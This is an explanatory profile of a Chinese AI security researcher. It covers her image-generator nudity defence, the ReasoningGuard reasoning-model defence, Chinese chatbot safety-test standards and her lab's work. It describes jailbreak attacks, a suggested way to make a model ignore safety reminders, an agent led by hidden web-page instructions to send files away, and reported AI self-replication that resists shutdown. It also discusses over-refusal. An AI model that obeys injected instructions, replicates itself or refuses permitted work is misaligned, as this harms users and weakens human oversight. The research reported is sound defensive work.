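An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's prompt. A developer who wants to prevent nude images can retrain the model to remove the concept, but this often spoils harmless pictures. The developer can also filter out the finished image, but then the user gets nothing. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the part of the picture that causes the problem.

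Their method relies on cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the unfinished image is linked to a particular word. At first, the map for "nude person" detected nudity poorly. It spread into the background, and in one picture it marked a cat, apparently because cats don't wear clothes. The team adjusted the numbers that represent the phrase until the map matched the exposed skin in the training pictures. Eight pictures were enough, five with nudity and three without.

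The generator then makes three estimates of the noise at each step: $\epsilon_0$ with no prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the user's prompt and $\epsilon_c$ for the unsafe concept. It combines them as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s\,\bigl[(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0) - S\,M\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0)\bigr].$$

The first difference pulls the image towards the prompt, with a strength set by $s$. The second pushes it away from nudity. $M$ is zero wherever the map detects nothing, so those parts of the image develop normally at that step. $S$ is larger where the map's confidence values are higher and when the exposed area is bigger.

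The team tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, using 931 sexual prompts collected from real use and generating four images per prompt. Detection software counted the exposed body parts. The team also used two sets of prompts from Ring-A-Bell and MMA, methods for getting past such defences. Finally, they generated images from 1,000 harmless captions and had another model score how well each image matched its caption.

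| Method | Match to harmless captions | Exposed parts: real prompts | Exposed parts: Ring-A-Bell | Exposed parts: MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.70 | 1,070 | 3,279 | 2,732 |
| SEGA (no retraining) | 0.70 | 155 | 1,097 | 945 |
| Detect-and-Guide (no retraining) | 0.72 | 86 | 389 | 612 |
| MACE (retraining) | 0.59 | 56 | 14 | 16 |
| AdvUnlearn (retraining) | 0.54 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| SalUn (retraining) | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

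On the real prompts, Detect-and-Guide removed 92% of the exposed parts and did not measurably harm ordinary pictures. SalUn removed all of them but made the generator much worse at following harmless captions. Detect-and-Guide looks like the better compromise for a public image service.

It is weaker against deliberate attacks. Five of the six retrained models did better on the MMA prompts, so Li and colleagues are too generous there when they describe its robustness as in line with that of the retrained models. The counts also depend on what the software treats as unsafe. Of the 86 exposed body parts that remained on the real prompts, 32 were male chests, which many services would allow.

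Some failures come from images the model has memorised from its training data. These take shape within the first few steps, but the defence starts only after five, when little of the image can still be changed. The team tested only nudity, so the results don't show whether the method would work for other content such as violence, which may be harder to confine to one region of a picture. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also switch the defence off.

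### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, and some services show it to the user. A refusal at the end is of little use if the reasoning already contains the harmful details. In *ReasoningGuard*, a paper accepted for the 2026 ACL conference on language processing, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models often recognise a harmful request at the start and then work out how to fulfil it anyway. They suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse in the final answer but leaves their tendency to follow instructions unchanged in the reasoning.

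ReasoningGuard interrupts the reasoning with a reminder. To find the right moment, it looks at attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token (a word or part of a word) when producing the next one. Within a window of at most 25 tokens, it calculates the average attention that each token $j$ receives from the tokens after it:

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i>j} A_{ij}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over the model's attention heads (units that each calculate attention separately), and $n_j$ is the number of later tokens in the window. The token with the highest average is called an attention sink. When the team marked by hand where models stopped restating the question and began working on it, the sinks were in much the same places.

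Right after the sink, ReasoningGuard inserts a sentence that begins with "Wait", reminds the model to be responsible, and asks whether it should answer at all. It then generates ten short continuations and keeps the one with the most attention on the inserted sentence, giving extra weight to attention that lasts. In the team's data, high-scoring continuations were almost always harmless, while low-scoring ones included both harmless and harmful text.

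The team tested the reminder in three positions on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that timing mattered. With the reminder at the beginning, the model became too cautious and scored only 0.56 on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. With the reminder after the first sentence, it scored 0.84 but fulfilled 45% of the unsafe requests in another test, SorryBench. With the attention method, it scored 0.81 on XSTest and fulfilled 16% of the unsafe requests in SorryBench.

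For the main results, the team used two sets of harmful questions and four jailbreak attacks. The figures below are averages over all six tests.

| Model | Unsafe reasoning, without and with the defence | Unsafe final answers, without and with the defence | Accuracy on knowledge and maths tests, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B version | 32.9% → 0.3% | 46.4% → 4.6% | 71.6% → 67.5% |
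| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B version | 26.1% → 0.4% | 41.8% → 5.7% | 70.2% → 68.1% |

This is a large improvement for a method that needs no training and makes generation only 5% to 9% slower. Accuracy falls modestly on average, though the Qwen version's score on a maths test fell from 92.9% to 84.5%. RealSafe-R1, a retrained alternative, did better on the Llama version's final answers, with 1.5% unsafe.

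The percentages are less precise than they look. Many come in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 questions per test. On one of the two question sets, the judge (GPT-4o) scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the reported rate counts only answers scored 5 as failures.

The defence also worked less well on some other models. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, fulfilled 52% of the SorryBench requests without ReasoningGuard and 36% with it. None of the four attacks was designed to get around ReasoningGuard. In the GAAvernor paper of 2020, Zhang and her co-authors tested their defence against attackers who knew how it worked, and the same test would be useful here. An attacker might tell the model in advance to expect a safety reminder and ignore it.

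Attention sinks can also help an attacker. Zhang co-wrote *Mirage in the Eyes*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper that uses them to make image-reading models describe things that aren't in the picture.

### Writing the rules for safety tests

Zhang says she helped draft China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued it as a technical document in February 2024, and a revised version became a national standard in April 2025. Companies use the standard to assess their chatbots, or hire someone else to do so, before offering them to the public in China.

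The 2024 text lists 31 risks under five headings: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical information. It requires three banks of test questions.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
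| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Unlike JADE, the third test penalises a chatbot for refusing too often. The questions it must answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious developer might prefer it to refuse.

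Whether a model near the limit passes depends partly on luck. If its true rate of unacceptable answers is 11%, it still has about a one in six chance of passing on a random sample of 1,000. The bigger weakness is that companies can write their own question banks. Two companies could both report 95% acceptable answers even if one asked blunt questions and the other disguised its questions as an attacker would. The standard recommends updating the bank at least once a month, which helps keep the questions current but doesn't stop companies from writing easy ones.

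A shared set of questions would make results more comparable. The 系统软件与安全实验室 (System Software and Security Lab) offers one based on the national standard and also publishes a safety ranking of general-purpose models. Under the 2024 text, a set covering the main content test would need at least 2,000 questions across all 31 risks. The lab presents the test set and the ranking as its own results, so Zhang's personal contribution to them is unclear.

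Her roles could conflict. She helps to write the rules, her laboratory supplies a test for them and ranks the models, and Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu, which all develop language models, have funded her research. There is no sign that this has affected any score. In a new field, the same few experts often do all these jobs, but the overlap is a good reason to let outsiders check the questions and the scoring.

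In 2026 her standards work turned to AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as browsing websites or running other software. Zhang attended TC260's first plenary meeting of the year in April as a member of a working group. In May she took part in a meeting of its AI security group, which discussed 16 national standards, including basic security requirements for agent applications. She has also contributed to standards and white papers on labelling AI-generated content and on interactive AI services.

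Agents are harder to test than chatbots. An agent can do damage without writing anything offensive, for example by following an instruction hidden in a web page and sending someone's files to a stranger. A bank of questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers wouldn't detect this, so the tester has to give the agent a task in a realistic setting and watch what it does. The laboratory has begun to build material for this kind of testing, such as a security ranking of web agents and a collection of running MCP servers called MCPZoo. MCP servers are programs that connect models to outside tools and data.

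### Public views

Zhang speaks often to Chinese industry and the press. Her most regular outlet is the Nandu Big Data Research Institute, which belongs to the newspaper group behind Southern Metropolis Daily and interviewed her five times between April 2025 and January 2026.

In the first of these interviews, she argued that large models, like people, need to learn the essence of safety. This fits the reasoning behind JADE, since a model that understood why a request was harmful should recognise it in any wording.

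Her later research complicates the argument a little. ReasoningGuard only inserts a sentence and teaches the model nothing, yet it makes unsafe answers much rarer, so the models must already have been able to recognise many of these requests as harmful. Detect-and-Guide similarly uses the image generator's existing knowledge to find nudity. In such cases the model doesn't apply the knowledge it has, and teaching it more about safety might not fix that. Both explanations could be true of different failures, and the weaker results on QwQ-32B suggest that a reminder isn't always enough.

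In two of the interviews, she discussed how prompts get around a model's guardrails and what to do about it. The July 2025 interview covered adversarial prompts, and the January 2026 interview covered the vague or coded prompts that people share on social media. This subject follows naturally from her work on JADE, except that ordinary users now do the rewording and pass on whatever works. Developers could collect these prompts from the same platforms and add them to their tests.

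The September 2025 interviews covered topics beyond JADE's. In one, she discussed AI-generated misinformation and her team's technical responses to it. In another, she explained how advertisements get into the answers of AI search engines and described the risks. Refusing to answer can't solve hidden advertising, because the user has asked a harmless question. The answer may be accurate, but someone has paid to influence it. A test would have to compare answers with and without the advertiser's material, or check whether the service labels the advertising.

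Most of her talks are about risks in products that people already use. In January 2024 she appeared on a podcast about the safety, ethics and governance of large models, and that September she joined a panel on the responsibility and future of AI at Alibaba's Apsara conference. In 2025 she spoke about the risks and governance of large models at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, about JADE at the Inclusion summit on the Bund, and about watermarks for tracing AI-generated content at a computing congress in October. In May 2026 she advised telecom and internet companies on using AI to defend their systems.

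None of the talks and interviews that Zhang lists has loss of control or catastrophic risk as its stated subject, and no public statement by her on either has been found. She may well have mentioned them in passing, since some of the titles are broad, such as "Security Risks and Governance for Large Language Models". The lack of statements doesn't imply that she is sceptical of these risks, since her research deals with harmful content and deliberate attacks, and journalists mostly ask her about those.

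### Self-replication, deception and the Whitzard name

People who know the laboratory from international news probably know it for a different line of research, on whether AI systems can copy themselves. In December 2024, Xudong Pan, Jiarun Dai, Yihe Fan and Min Yang reported that systems built on an open model from Meta and one from Alibaba made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. This work does concern loss of control, because a system that can copy itself is harder to shut down.

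Zhang is not an author of that study. Her own publication list is detailed enough to include papers from 2005, but it lists neither that study nor the laboratory's work on deception by AI systems. The studies shouldn't count as evidence of her views on AI risk, even though Pan and Yang were her most frequent co-authors.

The name Whitzard is also ambiguous. Fudan University lists Zhang as head of the Whitzard-AI team, but the laboratory has also used the name for an agent that finds and exploits software flaws. 江 (2026) reports in *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*, published by China Science Daily, that the agent came second in the world on CyberGym, a test with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. It succeeded on 91.2% of them using a single inexpensive model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for less than 5,000 yuan in total. 江 credits the agent to Yang's team and doesn't mention Zhang.
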